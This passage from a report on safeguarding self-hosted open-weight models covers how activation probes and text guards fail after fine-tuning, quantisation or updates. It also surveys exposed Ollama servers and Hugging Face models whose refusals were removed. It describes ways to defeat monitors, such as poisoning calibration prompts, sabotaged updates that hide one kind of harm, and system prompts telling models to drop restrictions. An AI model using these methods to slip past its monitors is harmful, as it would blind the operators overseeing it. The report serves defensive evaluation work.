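If both monitors responded only to the request, and in the same way, any success for A would be a matching failure for B, and Π would be 0. Latent Guard's median Π was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply. The latter was close to the 0.49 for a direct measure of how likely the model was to begin with a refusal. Every reading that clearly beat the refusal had a Π of at least 0.25.

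Such a monitor can still help flag requests that the model nearly refused, since it gives a score and the refusal is only a yes or no. But it is a poor check on the model, because anything that changes the model's decision tends to change the score too. It may be an especially bad choice for an operator who has unknowingly downloaded a model with its refusals removed, though this experiment didn't include altered models.

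Part of the gain also comes from how the study counted refusals, which was by looking for stock phrases. In a check of 135 replies counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Many of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. The true refusal rate is therefore above 32%, which makes the result for the end of the request look even worse.

Llama Guard 3 came last in Karne's test but second in the test by Mishra and colleagues, who allowed more false alarms, used different prompts and gave credit for catching requests that the model refused. A monitor's rank in one test is evidently a poor predictor of its rank in another.

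### Detectors that ignore the rule

Some monitors have to check answers against a written rule rather than a general idea of harm, such as a hospital's policy on keeping patient records. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) audited text guards and activation probes on such tasks across 20 areas of regulation.

The paper's own probe had an excellent AUROC of 0.952, but it scored 0.955 when refitted with the rule deleted from the input. Substituting a rule from an unrelated area also made no difference. A direction in the activations that separates positive film reviews from negative ones reached 0.914 on the same cases, which suggests that much of the task was telling whether a story sounded bad.

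To rule out such shortcuts, Sadhu and colleagues built groups of four cases by crossing two rules with two situations, so that the right verdict depends on both the rule and the situation. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days, and the other might require it to keep them for at least 90. A company that keeps them for 400 days breaks the first rule and obeys the second, while a company that deletes them after 30 days does the reverse.

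On these cases the existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, and Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard scored between 0.50 and 0.52. Low scores are expected for those two guards because they have fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule. But a guard designed to take a custom policy reached only 0.535. In a separate test it usually cited the right clause, yet it changed only 7% of its verdicts when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct. Training a new probe on the crossed cases raised the score to 0.67 at best. An ordinary language model scored 0.507 with one-word answers and 0.849 with step-by-step reasoning, although the step-by-step test covered only 40 of the 200 groups.

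Probes for harm in general have a similar problem. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports that probes which separate harmful from harmless requests well across broad collections can still block legitimate questions on a sensitive subject, or miss harmful ones. A nurse and a poisoner may ask about the same drug, so telling them apart still requires context, even with access to the model's activations.

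### Why Anthropic's probe added something

These results seem to conflict with *Constitutional Classifiers++*, in which a probe and a text classifier worked better together than either did alone. The studies differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Karne | Mishra and colleagues | *Constitutional Classifiers++* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text monitored | Request | Request | Request and answer |
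| Probe's training data | 3,000 general prompts | Up to 4,000 general prompts | Synthetic exchanges about the targeted weapons |
| Harm covered | Many kinds | Many kinds | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Harmful test material | Reworded requests | Reworded requests and stock jailbreaks | About 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers |
| False-alarm setting | 1% of ordinary chats | Median 4.5% of difficult prompts | 0.1% of ordinary chats |
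| Main measure | Answered requests missed | Harmful prompts caught, compared with refusal | Attack success and correlation of scores |

The most important difference is probably that Anthropic's probe could react to the answer as it appeared. However indirectly someone asks, a useful harmful answer has to contain the harmful information in some form. The leaderboard's argument is also about the response the model is producing, so tests on requests alone don't refute it. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) offers some direct evidence for that argument. Its probe on the start of the answer caught attacks that Llama Guard 3 missed entirely, though the probe seemed to react to the wording of compliance rather than to harm.

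A probe's training data also affects how well it works. Anthropic trained its probe on examples of the exact harm it had to detect, labelled by a larger classifier. Kramár and colleagues likewise trained their probes on cyberattack requests, and the best ones performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro instructed to judge the same prompts. A general probe trained on a few thousand mixed prompts is a weaker monitor. Karne's test set also contains few of the requests that Anthropic cares most about, because the model used to rewrite the requests refused to rewrite 29 of them, most of them biological.

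*Constitutional Classifiers++* makes only a narrow claim about independence, which is that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Those two text classifiers were closely related models trained on the same kind of data, so this is an easy standard to meet. Anthropic also chose the weights for combining each pair using the same exchanges on which it reported the results, which tends to make the results look better. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifier did.

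Karne's figures weakly support the same conclusion. At a combined false-alarm rate of 1%, pairs of one text guard and one internal monitor missed an average of 7 more requests than expected if their misses were independent. The average excess was about 10 for two text guards and 15 for two internal monitors. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in each count. A probe can add some information that a text guard lacks and still not add enough to justify its extra false alarms. Anthropic avoided many of those extra false alarms by adding the monitors' scores together instead of blocking whenever either one raised an alarm.

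### Retraining on several wordings

If monitors flag blunt wording rather than harm, an operator can train them on harmful requests worded in several ways. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those test requests when they were worded indirectly. Each version of the guard had a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats.

| Training data | Recall, answered requests | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless requests with alarming words flagged | Average recall on 24 other test sets |
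|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; guard as released | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |

Training the guard only on harmful requests taught it a new shortcut, which was to treat indirect wording as unsafe. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings largely corrected this. The resulting guard missed about 12 of the 105 answered requests instead of 80.

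The remaining problem is that the retrained guard flags more innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as a programmer asking how to kill a process. It flagged 9.4% of such questions, up from 0.4% before retraining. Karne cut that to 4.8% by adding harmless requests with alarming words, in all three wordings, to the training data and penalising changes to the guard's original verdicts on harmless text. Recall on the answered requests barely changed, but recall on requests framed as persuasive arguments fell from 36% to 23%.

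Karne also tried a more obvious remedy, adding 1,350 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones, taken from a public test of excessive refusal. Many of them used indirect language, so the guard learned to give such language less weight, and its average recall on the other test sets fell back to 44%. The side effects also vary between guards. The same training raised Llama Guard 3's recall on the answered requests from 5% to 91%, but the guard then flagged 30% of the harmless questions with alarming words.

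Karne did not retrain any internal monitor. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) retrained one for a related task, detecting harmful requests that lead a model to use a web tool. A probe trained without harmless requests on the same subjects wrongly flagged 91 to 100% of such requests. After retraining with these examples, the probe caught at least 98% of the harmful requests at a 5% false-positive rate, and so did a simple classifier that read only the text. Better training examples may therefore help probes as much as text guards, but the operator would have to refit the probe after changing the protected model.

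## How updates, fine-tuning and compression weaken a monitor by accident

Operators who host a model usually modify or replace it over time. A hospital may fine-tune the model on its own records, compress it to fit a smaller graphics processor, and swap it for a newer release a few months later. The usual way to compress a model is *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A common way to fine-tune one on limited hardware is *LoRA*, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. *QLoRA* trains an adapter on top of a quantised model. If the hospital keeps its old activation monitor through these changes, the monitor may stop working without any error message.

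### Ranking and threshold

Suppose an update changes a request's activations from **h** to **h** + **d**. The raw score of a fixed linear probe, **w** · **h** + *b*, then changes by **w** · **d**. If that amount varies between requests, some harmless requests may score above harmful ones, and the probe's ranking gets worse. If it is the same for every request, the ranking stays as it was, but every score shifts relative to the threshold.

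For example, suppose the raw scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful requests follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the harmless requests. The table shows what happens if an update raises or lowers every score by 1.

| | Harmless requests flagged, of 10,000 | Harmful requests caught, of 100 | AUROC |
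|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 100 | 75 | 0.98 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 920 | 95 | 0.98 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 4 | 37 | 0.98 |

An operator who checked only the AUROC would find nothing wrong, even though a rise in the monitor's scores would give staff nine times as many false alarms and a fall would let most harmful requests through.

### Which updates spoil the ranking

In June 2026, Duan measured how much updates to Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B damaged the ranking. Duan trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to tell unsafe requests from innocent ones that sound unsafe. Duan then applied up to twelve updates to each model without changing the probes. With six layers and five training samples per probe, this gave 2,520 tests. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a big drop, and a probe with an AUROC below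 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | Unusable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, several methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Merging the adapter made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning and not from how the operator serves the result. Big drops were much more common for some monitoring tasks than for others, occurring in 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for telling unsafe requests from innocent ones. Some of the updates trained the models to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the 57%. In a small additional check, probes on the model's answers lost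 0.08 of AUROC, while probes on the prompt lost 0.03. Monitoring the answer may catch more, but it seems to need more upkeep.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) found the same contrast on Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning on just 256 examples lowered the performance of ordinary fixed probes by 8.1 points, while quantisation alone caused no comparable drop.

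Duan also tried to predict the damage using facts an operator has before testing the updated model, such as the kind of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 to 0.72 with the actual damage, compared with 0.58 to 0.64 for simple averages of past results. The gain was smallest for a model that was not in the predictor's training data. Predictions this accurate can help an operator decide which monitors to test first, but they don't justify skipping the tests.

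The information a probe needs usually survives an update. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Another repair, *realignment*, is less laborious and needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a matrix *A* that maps the new activations back onto the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations *A***h**. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan's standard was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC or scored above 0.70, but the probes for personal information returned to about their original performance.

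A probe's confidence is a poor warning that the probe has stopped working. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues shifted a safety classifier's input embeddings by about one degree. The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing, but its average confidence fell by only 14%. The shift was artificial and did far more damage than Duan's real updates typically did.

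### When only the threshold fails

In November, Shire and Kim (2026) measured how many harmless requests a probe flags when its threshold also stays fixed, which Duan did not report. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with a public successor, and scored prompts from the same collections again. Their paper, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, reports 18 tests on 16 updates.

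Half of the tests mostly replaced a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its chat version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of these nine. In the worst case, with Mistral-7B, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC slipped only from 0.917 to 0.911. The other nine tests mostly updated models that already had chat training, and the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. Shire and Kim caution that the two groups also differed in how they formatted prompts. Four tests in the second group resemble what a self-hosting operator would do, which is to replace a chat model with its next release:

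| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.2 | 73% → 74% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The Mistral update is the most worrying of these because an operator would see only a welcome fall in alarms. None of the 18 probes had gone stale by Duan's criteria.

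A shift and a stretch of the harmless scores explain most of these changes. Let μ<sub>0</sub> and σ<sub>0</sub> be the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ<sub>1</sub> and σ<sub>1</sub> those after it. Shire and Kim replaced each old score *x* with

μ<sub>1</sub> + (*x* − μ<sub>0</sub>) σ<sub>1</sub> / σ<sub>0</sub>

and counted how many of the results reached the old threshold. This came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 tests across several layers, and in 17 of the 22 where the rate had moved appreciably. A shift without a stretch managed only 46 of the 63.

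A simpler check an operator can use is to count how many stored harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. In 156 tests at different layers, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC detected 2% of the doubled or halved cases.

A simple repair is to set a new threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts, which brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine tests of the first group. Recall may not recover, however. In the worst Mistral case, it was 40% before the update and 35% after the repair. Realignment doesn't remove the need for a new threshold. It preserved the ranking, but the false-positive rate still missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the matrix and in 13 of 27 with another.

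The stored prompts need protection because an intruder could weaken the monitor by tampering with them, without touching the monitor itself. If an intruder slips ten high-scoring harmful prompts in among the 1,000, those ten use up the whole 1% allowance, and the new threshold ends up above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful requests.

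Fine-tuning meant to make a model safer may disturb the probe's threshold most. After 25 training steps on safety data, the false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer of Mistral-7B was 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instructions raised it to 1.6 times the target. Shire and Kim suggest that safety training pushes harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful, though they trained only one adapter for each combination of data and training length.

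Neither Duan nor Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold after quantisation, so quantisation's good record applies only to the ranking. Shire and Kim cite a study in which another form of compression, pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, lowered the share of prompts that a fixed probe flagged.

### The same weights under different settings

Even an unchanged model doesn't always produce identical activations for the same input. Graphics processors handle requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which they add numbers, which affects the rounding. The number format also affects rounding. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested these effects in September on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B, with three batch sizes, one 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats. Khatri trained 768 probes under one set-up, ran them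 under others, and compared the verdicts one by one.

Only 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes on the prompt, compared with 2.8% for probes on the twentieth token of the answer. Rounding can change which of two nearly equal next words the model picks, and the model then writes a different answer. With one common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size made a quarter of the answers diverge by the twentieth token. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with about 0.15% where it had not. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

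The changes went both ways about equally, so accuracy moved by only 0.3 points, and an operator who tracked accuracy alone would miss most of them. When someone investigates a complaint, running the same prompt again may not reproduce the original alarm, so it is better to save the answer and run the monitor on that exact text. The probes classified film reviews and spam, but Khatri expects safety probes to be affected more because they have to work at low false-positive rates on harder material.

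One combination failed outright because Gemma's activations exceeded the largest number that one of the 16-bit formats can hold, and most of the stored values became "not a number". Under standard floating-point rules, such a value never exceeds a threshold, so a simple monitor would raise no alarms. The model's answers would also be meaningless, which an operator should notice.

### Text guards and a new style of answer

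Quantising or fine-tuning the protected model changes the text that a text guard receives, but not how the guard scores a given text, because the guard has its own weights. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 text guards on answers from Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models, including copies with their refusals removed. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. ShieldGemma 9B scored 62% on the Qwen answers and 51% on the Gemma answers, while NemotronGuard scored 79% and 84%. Qwen3Guard 8B scored 84% on both. The two sets of answers also differed in content, so style may not explain the whole gap in scores.

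Switching to a model that writes out its reasoning gives the guard text that is harder to judge. The guards averaged 66% on reasoning, compared with 76% on prompts and 71% on final answers. Tone can also matter. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that guards give different scores to paraphrases of the same answer, and that small guards' scores vary more. A hospital that fine-tunes its model to sound warmer could therefore change its guard's verdicts without changing the medical content.

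Changes elsewhere in the application have similar effects. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five guards by adding harmless encyclopaedia passages to harmful prompts, as a system does when it looks up documents before answering. This reversed 11% of the guards' verdicts on the prompts, and 72% of those reversals turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. It also reversed 8% of verdicts on answers, although the answers had not changed.

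### Harmless fine-tuning and refusals

The fine-tuning that disrupts an activation monitor can also weaken the model's refusals, even when nobody intends it to. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on ordinary, harmless instructions. The table shows attack success rates on a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model and method | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
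|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 6% | 2% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7% | 64% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 7% | 5% | 9% |

After training on 100 examples with all weights updated, Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell from 69% to 55%, which a careful operator would notice. Qwen's fell only from 74% to 70%, so a test of general ability would have given little warning. LoRA did much less damage here, but it isn't reliably safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened refusals in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

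Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model still had an internal signal for refusal, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it in the last layers. Replacing the final layer's activations with those of the original model restored 97% of the preference for refusing. Ten examples of refusals were enough to reduce attack success to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. A monitor on the middle layers might therefore still detect the signal it needs if the operator refits it. Until then, one fine-tuning run may have weakened both the refusals and the monitor, so it is worth keeping a separate text guard.

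### What to check after an update

These studies suggest a fairly short set of tests. The limits come from Duan and from Shire and Kim, where those papers set one. These limits are conventions, and an operator can tighten them.

| Check | Data | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate at the threshold in use | Stored harmless requests from the service's own traffic | It is at least double or at most half the target: set a new threshold |
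| Recall at the same threshold, for each kind of harm | Labelled harmful requests that nobody used to train the probe | It falls by 10 points: refit the probe |
| AUROC | Both sets | It falls by 0.05, or below 0.70: realign or refit, then set a new threshold |
| Refusals, with the guards off | The harmful requests, with a judge for the answers | Attack success is clearly higher than before: add refusal examples or go back to the old model |
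| Text guard on answers | New answers from the updated model to both sets | The false-positive or recall limit above is breached |

Operators need the harmful requests even if the false-positive rate looks normal. Shire and Kim trained sabotaged updates, each meant to hide one kind of harm from the monitor. For one of the three kinds tested, three of five attempts worked without changing AUROC or the estimated false-positive rate enough to raise an alarm. Labelled requests of that kind exposed every case. An operator who downloads updates from strangers should keep these requests private.

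A thousand harmless requests are barely enough to check a 1% false-positive target. A healthy monitor could flag anywhere from 4 to 17 of them by chance, so the operator could easily think its rate had halved. With 5,000 requests the range is about 37 to 64, and a doubling or halving stands out.

Fine-tuning and new releases require the full set of tests. After quantisation, a smaller sample may be enough to measure AUROC, but the threshold and the refusals still need checking, because compression can change a model's refusals without reducing its general quality. After a change of batch size or number format, the operator can run a sample under both set-ups and count how many verdicts differ.

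## Surveys of exposed servers and of modified models in circulation

The tests described so far apply to operators who have a guard and want it to work. Many people who run open-weight models may have no guard, and nobody keeps a register of these operators. Researchers have looked for evidence on servers that accept requests from anyone on the internet and in public collections of downloadable models.

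### Scanning for open servers

Most scans look for Ollama, a popular free program for running language models on one's own hardware. An ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the official ready-packaged version accepts outside connections by default. Ollama has no built-in login, so anyone who finds an open server can use, copy or delete its models and add new ones.

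The largest count comes from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a joint project with Censys, a company that maps the internet. Over 293 days, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries. They also collected what the servers disclose on request, such as models, supported operations and, in some cases, system prompts.

Just over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model ask other software to run code or fetch a file. SentinelLABS considers tool calling over an open connection the most severe risk it found. But advertising tool calling only means that the model supports it, and the operator may never have connected the model to a tool.

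At least 201 hosts, about one in 870, had standard prompt templates that told the model to drop its safety restrictions. This is a lower bound on how common the practice is. The researchers could read only the prompts that servers disclosed, and because they counted standard templates, they could have missed operators who used different wording. Applications can also send their own instructions with each request, which would not appear on the server, and an operator whose model has already lost its refusals doesn't need such a prompt.

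### Why the counts differ

The 175,108 total covers many months, and far fewer servers are open at any one time. More than a third of the hosts were observed only once, while the 13% observed more than 100 times accounted for nearly 76% of all observations.

Xu and colleagues measured this turnover by scanning every public IPv4 address once a day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 152,137 exposed addresses in all, but only 13,254 on an average day. Half of the addresses were open on five days or fewer, and about 10% were open on at least 90 days. Home internet providers often reassign addresses, so the yearly total probably counts some computers several times.

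Some apparent servers are *honeypots*, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found 21,100 hosts in a one-day snapshot, but removing those that offered suspiciously many services left about 10,600. The researchers then sent two harmless questions to every model listed on the remaining servers, and only about 1,500 servers answered at least one.

The most recent scan is from 10 November 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*, reports that the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers, with more in Germany than in any other country.

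| Scan | Period | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | One day, September 2025 | Hosts on any port, without likely decoys | 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 293 days | All hosts ever seen | 175,108 |
| Xu and colleagues | 362 days, to February 2026 | Addresses on Ollama's usual port | 152,137 in all; 13,254 on an average day |
| Rapid7, reported by Cornelißen | 10 November 2026 | Open servers | 7,675 |

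The surveys used different methods, so the last row does not show that exposure has fallen. Over a quarter of the servers Censys found used a port other than the usual one, so the choice of ports alone can change a count considerably. In the only series that used the same method throughout, the daily number rose by 53%, from 10,473 to 16,059. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys also found a 63% rise in exposed AI-related infrastructure of all kinds in nine months.

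### Reachable does not mean misused

An open server could belong to a student who followed a tutorial, a company that forgot a firewall, or a researcher running a decoy. In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) ran four decoys that imitated Ollama without running a model, to find out what strangers do with such servers. Over 84 days from June to September 2026, the decoys received 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses.

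Most of this traffic came from automated software finding the servers and listing their models. A typical address sent two or three requests, while one sent more than 60,000 to a single type of decoy. Some requests were real attacks, including attempts to install cryptocurrency miners, extract information and get the supposed model to use tools. The study is good evidence that attackers look for open servers, but the decoys gave canned answers, so it can't show how often people get harmful help from real servers.

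Rapid7's results come closer to showing intrusion. A model that a stranger loads or creates appears in the server's model list, and 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%) had entries that suggested outside access. Some entries were only markers, consistent with someone testing what they could do on the server, though leaving them still meant changing something on another person's machine.

This ability gives outsiders some of an operator's powers. If an insurer leaves its Ollama server open, a stranger may be able to load a model that does not refuse requests and run it at the insurer's expense. If the insurer's text guard runs in the chat application, it will not check requests that the stranger sends directly to the model server.

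### Absent, switched off or altered

Accounts of "models without guardrails" often combine three conditions. An operator may never have installed a guard, may have installed one and switched it off, or may be running a model that someone has modified to remove its refusals. These conditions need different remedies, since a ready-made text guard won't help if the operator has deliberately switched guards off.

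Internet scans provide little evidence about the first condition because they reach the model server, and a guard in a separate application is invisible from there. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that only 2% of 36,769 exposed AI endpoints had a login barrier. That is a serious security failing, but a server without a login may still have a guard that checks the content of requests. It is a reasonable guess that neglected servers seldom have well-maintained guards. Xu and colleagues looked at servers with five known security flaws, and at most 2.9% of the affected addresses later showed a repaired version of the software.

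None of these surveys counted guards that operators had installed and then disabled. The closest evidence is the 201 prompt templates, but these are instructions to the model and don't switch off a separate classifier. A model with strong refusal training may not follow them.

The third condition, an altered model, is hard to detect from a scan because the model still belongs to the same family. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families, and each total could include altered copies. Researchers have looked for evidence about altered models on the sites where people share them.

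### Counting altered models

The main site for sharing models is Hugging Face, which had about two million models of all kinds in 2025, according to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*, reported that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models on the site had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards. The article describes what was removed as "safety filters and guardrails", but in this report's terms it is the refusal training.

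10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates original alterations from copies. The researchers searched for telltale words in several languages and collected everything from 15 prolific accounts, which gave 17,727 candidates published between January 2024 and early March 2026. A language model then sorted them. It rejected 30% as false positives, which shows how unreliable a raw keyword count would be. The remaining 12,360 were:

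| Type of upload | Number |
|---|---|
| Original altered models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of altered models | 8,164 |
| Merges of altered models with others | 547 |
| Harmful training datasets | 178 |

There were about 2.4 compressed copies for every original. Compression lets a model run on an ordinary computer, so the copies probably matter more to unskilled users than the originals. Nobody checked the language model's classifications against human judgements, so the totals could be too high or too low. The totals also leave out private collections and other hosting sites.

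Average production rose from about 89 originals a month to about 338 after November 2025, when a new tool reduced the alteration to a single command. Most people who publish altered models do so only once, but three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies.

In an earlier academic study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier that used a model's description, parent models and training data to infer whether it was "uncensored". The classifier identified 11,598 such models among 17,104 candidates. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total.

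That total includes any model without proper safeguards, even ordinary models whose developers never added any. The most popular, with nearly 20 million downloads, is one of these. At least seven of the ten most downloaded are original releases from established developers, and those seven account for about 40% of all the downloads. The study is useful evidence that people widely download models that lack safety training, but it greatly overstates the demand for models whose safety training somebody has removed.

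### What tags and downloads can show

Uploaders write their own tags and descriptions, so they can alter a model without mentioning it or advertise an alteration that barely works. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models they had identified and found that these answered 69% of harmful prompts without a recognisable refusal, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. The label is clearly informative, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will answer everything. In the same study, simple keyword matching classified only 74% of models correctly. Even this may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers had labelled many of their examples using tags and descriptions.

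Surveys that search for tags can count models labeled as modified, but they provide almost no information about unlabeled ones. They are particularly bad at finding altered models uploaded as the original, which should worry an honest operator most.

Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a model. A company's servers may download the same file every time they restart, and one person can download a model once and serve it to thousands. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks the use of open models, describes historical download data as prone to large and unexplained variations. The counts also leave out downloads from other sites, and Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models they studied had spread to other platforms.

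10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended altered models. The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. This growth began before the surge in newly altered models and coincided with easier installation through Ollama, which suggests that convenience affects use more than the number of available models does.

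The same classifier labeled 411 of the applications, a quarter, as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. Chatbots were the largest group at 37%, followed by security tools and document-processing software at 16% each. Public code is a poor sample of misuse because a careful criminal has no reason to publish an application, and a published application may have no users.

### Whether to host them

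Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, according to Stokel-Walker. The policy lets the company remove content and suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* notes that users can contest its decisions. Enforcement depends heavily on complaints. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a model opens a public discussion about it. The company's earlier *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* defended judging each case in context, because a model can produce such varied output.

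It is hard to decide what a model is "designed" to do. Removing refusals makes a model more willing to write malicious code, but also more willing to discuss a crime novel. In October 2026, the platform removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for cyberattacks, but it did not tell Stokel-Walker why comparable models remained. If the marketing was the deciding factor, an uploader could comply by rewriting the description without changing the weights.

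Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that the collection naturally attracts criminals. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone models with the safeguards already removed. The difference has narrowed for small models, which a novice can now alter with one command. It probably remains wide for the largest models, because altering them takes expensive hardware that a person who downloads a compressed copy may not need. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, worries that open models are now nearly as capable as the best closed ones.

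A developer of one tool for removing refusals said that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine" and implies nothing about what its user intends. The practice has clear legitimate uses. Security staff need to reproduce attacks to defend against them, and Wu and colleagues used models without refusals to test whether text guards catch harmful answers. Many of the document-processing applications may only need a model that doesn't stop halfway through an unpleasant file. Andrew Arditi, one of the researchers who discovered the refusal direction, said he felt "a bit torn".

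*AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) describes an open letter in support of open weights, published in July by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and endorsed by Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft. Huang argued that open models let universities and small firms build on advanced AI, and that more people can find and fix flaws when the weights are public. His argument supports releasing original models, but it doesn't settle whether a platform should also distribute versions with their safeguards removed. The signatories have commercial interests in open models, as do Anthropic and OpenAI, which did not endorse the letter, in closed ones.

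Removing models may also achieve less than either side assumes. 10a Labs argues that taking down an original does little once other accounts have copied it, and that acting against the few accounts behind most of the compressed copies would do more. One of the three largest of these accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the survey, along with its 936 compressed copies. 10a Labs says these persist elsewhere, but it did not count how many survived or check whether people found them harder to obtain.

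## The case of GLM-5.3

Z.ai, the Chinese company that wrote the open-weight risk framework with Concordia AI, developed GLM-5.3. The model became available to download around the end of August, and Hugging Face removed a derivative of it in October. By the end of October, government institutes in the US and Japan, a competitor and a security company had all tested GLM-5.3, so there is an unusually full record of what happened before and after its release.

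### The two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the company had trained the model specifically to find software vulnerabilities, letting it practise in controlled environments. Z.ai said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so capable. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* describes a "trusted access" programme that initially limited the most sensitive security functions to selected partners and verified users.

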